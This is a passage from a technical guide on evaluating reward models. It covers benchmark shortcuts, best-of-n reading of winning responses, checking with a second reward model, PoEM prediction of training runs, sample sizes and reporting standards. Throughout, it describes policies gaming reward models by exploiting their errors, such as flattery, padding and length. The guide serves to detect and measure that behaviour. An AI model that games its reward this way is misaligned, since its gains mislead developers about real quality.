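Zhou and Li used language models to write the prompts and responses, though they inspected 20% of the tasks by hand. Some responses may suit more than one prompt, which would make the highest possible score less than 100%. Zhou and Li didn't test whether reward models with high scores lead to better policies.

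A test for a specialised use can also contain shortcuts. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers counselling conversations that extend over six sessions. Three licensed practitioners checked a sample of 200 pairs and agreed with the labels on 86%, 92% and 94% of them. But the preferred responses came from the original counselling cases, while the rejected ones were written by language models told to include subtle flaws. A reward model might therefore succeed by recognising where a response came from.

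The benchmark's rankings of reward models correlated at 0.70 with best-of-16 results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The comparison appears to cover nine reward models, which is far too few for a difference this small to mean anything. The results were also scored by textual similarity to a reference counsellor's response, which favours a benchmark that treats such responses as correct.

### Reading the responses that win

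Best-of-n selection concentrates a reward model's worst errors in a set of responses small enough for people to read. In the earlier example, where 0.5% of responses were exploits, a random sample of 20 would have only a 10% chance of containing even one. Among 20 winners of best-of-256, about 14 would be exploits. Finding them would require generating 5,120 responses but reading only 20.

To plot a full curve, the developer increases n in steps and, at each step, has people compare the winners with ordinary responses from the same policy. Overoptimisation begins where people's preference for the winners stops rising.

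OpenAI drew a similar curve for its summarisation policies in 2020, using PPO with penalties of different strengths. Light optimisation against an early reward model improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also reports that human raters found best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average score to be similar in quality. This suggests that a best-of-n curve can indicate how PPO will perform while using less compute, though the two methods' results differed for some reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

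### A second reward model

Checking a policy with human labels throughout training is slow, so developers sometimes use a second reward model instead. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then used one model to train the policy with PPO and the other only to score the policy's responses.

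The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's score was lower than the first's, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first model. Large reward models were more robust than small ones. The team repeated the comparison with seven sizes of policy and seven sizes of checking model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

Giving up half the data may not reduce accuracy much. In OpenAI's summarisation work, doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by only about 1.1%. A more serious limitation is that both reward models may fail in the same way, as Bai and colleagues acknowledged.

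To see why, write the two models' scores for a response as

$$r_1 = q + s + e_1, \qquad r_2 = q + s + e_2$$

where q is the response's true quality, s is an error that both models make, and e₁ and e₂ are errors specific to each. Optimising against r₁ raises q, s and e₁. The second score includes s too, so comparing r₁ with r₂ reveals only the rise in e₁.

Suppose all four parts are independent and normally distributed, q has a variance of 1, and each error has a variance of 0.5. If best-of-n raises the first score by 2 points, quality accounts for 1 point, the shared error for 0.5 and the specific error for 0.5. The second score rises by 1.5 points. The developer sees a gap of 0.5 points between the two scores, but the first score overstates the improvement in quality by 1 point.

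Two models trained on separate halves of the same raters' data share errors. If the raters favour flattery or longer responses, that bias appears in both halves, so both models can learn it. If the data contain no examples of some kind of exploit, neither model has learned to penalise it.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied groups of reward models. Models that performed similarly on held-out data could give very different rewards when used to train policies, and optimising one model's score did not always raise another's. A second model can therefore catch some errors. Averaging the rewards from several models also helped, particularly when the models had been pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. Some reward hacking still occurred because all the models in a group made similar errors.

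The second model should therefore differ from the first in as many ways as practical, ideally including its base model, its rater pool, and the policies that generated the responses. Agreement between the two models is still weaker evidence than new human labels. Bai and colleagues describe the rigorous test as having people compare snapshots of the policy from different stages of training.

### Predicting a training run

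A developer who has already trained several policies from the same starting model may be able to preview the effect of a new reward model without another training run. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use the same formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty as the earlier analysis of sycophancy. It implies that if the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, with weights aₖ, the new ideal policy is

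$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x) \prod_k \left(\frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{a_k}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy and π₁, π₂ and so on are the policies already trained with other rewards. For a reward that isn't a known combination of old ones, the method has four steps:

1. Score a small set of responses with the new reward model.
2. Find the weights that best predict these scores from how much each existing policy has raised or lowered the responses' log-probabilities.
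3. Measure how well the weights predict scores on prompts left out of the fit. This share of explained variation is the coverage.
4. If coverage is high, generate new responses by combining the policies' next-word probabilities with the same weights.

Hamidieh and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-0.6B and compared the policies they predicted with policies they trained. For combinations of known reward models, the predicted policies achieved 78% to 108% of the trained policies' gain in reward. They also predicted the effect of an 8-billion-parameter reward model from policies trained with five smaller models of the same family. The predicted policy matched the trained policy's gain and was closer to that policy than a second training run was.

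Entirely new rewards were harder to predict. The team held out 50 rewards in turn and predicted each one from others in the same set. A prediction counted as a failure if it achieved less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting policy. Three of 23 predictions with high coverage failed, compared with 15 of 27 with low coverage.

Coverage is therefore a useful filter, but the threshold had to change between experiments. It was 0.3 for two sets of rewards and the median for the third, where every value was below 0.3. For another set of reward models, coverage was close to zero but the predictions still achieved more than half of the gain.

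The method is likely to miss rare exploits. If a reward model greatly overvalues a response that appears once in 10,000, a few hundred scored responses probably won't include it, and coverage will look unaffected. The researchers also haven't tested the method with large models, long training runs or new training prompts. Even an accurate prediction shows only what the new policy would write, so people still have to judge whether those responses are any good.

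### How many pairs does a comparison need?

Any test set must be large enough to distinguish the candidate reward models. Suppose two models rank the responses differently on a share D of the pairs. If no scores are tied, exactly one model is right on each of these pairs. On the other pairs, both are right or both are wrong, so those pairs don't affect the difference in accuracy.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, the developer needs about

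$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(D - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. Suppose D is 20% and δ is 2 percentage points. The better model is then the only one right on 11% of pairs, and the worse model is the only one right on 9%. The formula gives about 3,900 pairs. A developer who treated accuracies of 72% and 70% as unrelated would need about 8,100. With the 2,332 pairs in the earlier example, the chance of detecting a 2-point difference is only about 58%.

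The developer can save most of the labelling cost by scoring the unlabelled pairs with both models first, then labelling only the pairs that the models rank differently, about 780 of the 3,900. These labels show which model is more accurate and by how much, but not how accurate either model is overall.

Random errors in a quarter of the labels halve the measured difference, which raises the number the developer needs to about 15,700 pairs, or about 3,100 labels.

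These figures also assume independent pairs. When pairs share prompts or raters, the developer should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related pairs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A developer would need roughly three to six times as many pairs to achieve the precision such software reports.

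Comparing many models also produces false positives. Ten equally accurate models allow 45 pairwise comparisons, and about two of these will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can correct for this, calculate sample sizes, and account for grouped data.

### An order for a limited budget

A team with few labels should begin with tests that could rule out a reward model using only a few of them, and leave the tests that need many labels for the candidates that pass. The numbers below are illustrative and are based on two candidates that disagree on 20% of pairs.

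1. **Are the data and training code sound?** Split the data by prompt, and by rater where possible. Compare accuracy with that of a rule that always picks the longer response, and with the estimated ceiling. Little or no advantage over the length rule suggests that the model has learned little else, and a score above the ceiling suggests leakage. This needs no new labels.
2. **Which candidates are clearly worse?** Score about 620 pairs that resemble actual use, then label the 125 or so on which two candidates disagree. This is enough to detect a 5-point difference. It isn't worth paying for enough labels to detect a 2-point difference, because such a small lead says little about which model will train the better policy.
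3. **What does the reward model wrongly reward?** Add padding, flattery, unwarranted confidence and new formatting to a few hundred responses, and have people check about 100 of the edits. Any fault that the policy could exploit on every prompt needs fixing before training.
4. **How strongly can the team optimise?** Have raters compare 200 winners with ordinary responses at each of n = 4, 16, 64 and 256. If people's preference for the winners falls as n grows, collect more labels on those winners and retrain the reward model. This takes 800 labels, and a team that only plans to use best-of-n can stop here.
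5. **Is a full training run worthwhile?** Run short training runs with the two best candidates, using the intended optimiser. Have raters compare each resulting policy with the starting policy on 200 prompts. A team with suitable existing policies could try PoEM first.
6. **When should training stop?** During the full run, use a second reward model to decide when to look more closely, and label about 200 new pairs from the current policy each time.

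Steps 2 to 5 take about 1,400 labels. A team with a smaller budget can read 20 winners of best-of-256 before paying for a full curve.

### What a published figure should state

Readers can't interpret an accuracy figure without knowing how the developer produced it. A report should include:

- the number of pairs, prompts and raters, with a confidence interval that accounts for grouping
- how the developer split the data, and what overlap remains
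- who labelled the test pairs, under what instructions, and with how many votes per label
- how many ties or contested pairs the developer removed
- inter-rater agreement before any filtering or discussion, with an estimated ceiling
- where the prompts came from and which policies wrote the responses
- how the calculation treats equal scores, and whether the developer used the test set to choose the model
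- accuracy in each important category, and separately for pairs where the better response is shorter
- the accuracy of a simple length rule on the same pairs.

When a report compares models, Miller recommends also including the difference in score between each pair of models, the standard error of that difference, and the correlation between the two models' results. Adding the share of preference pairs that the two models rank differently lets readers check whether the test was large enough.
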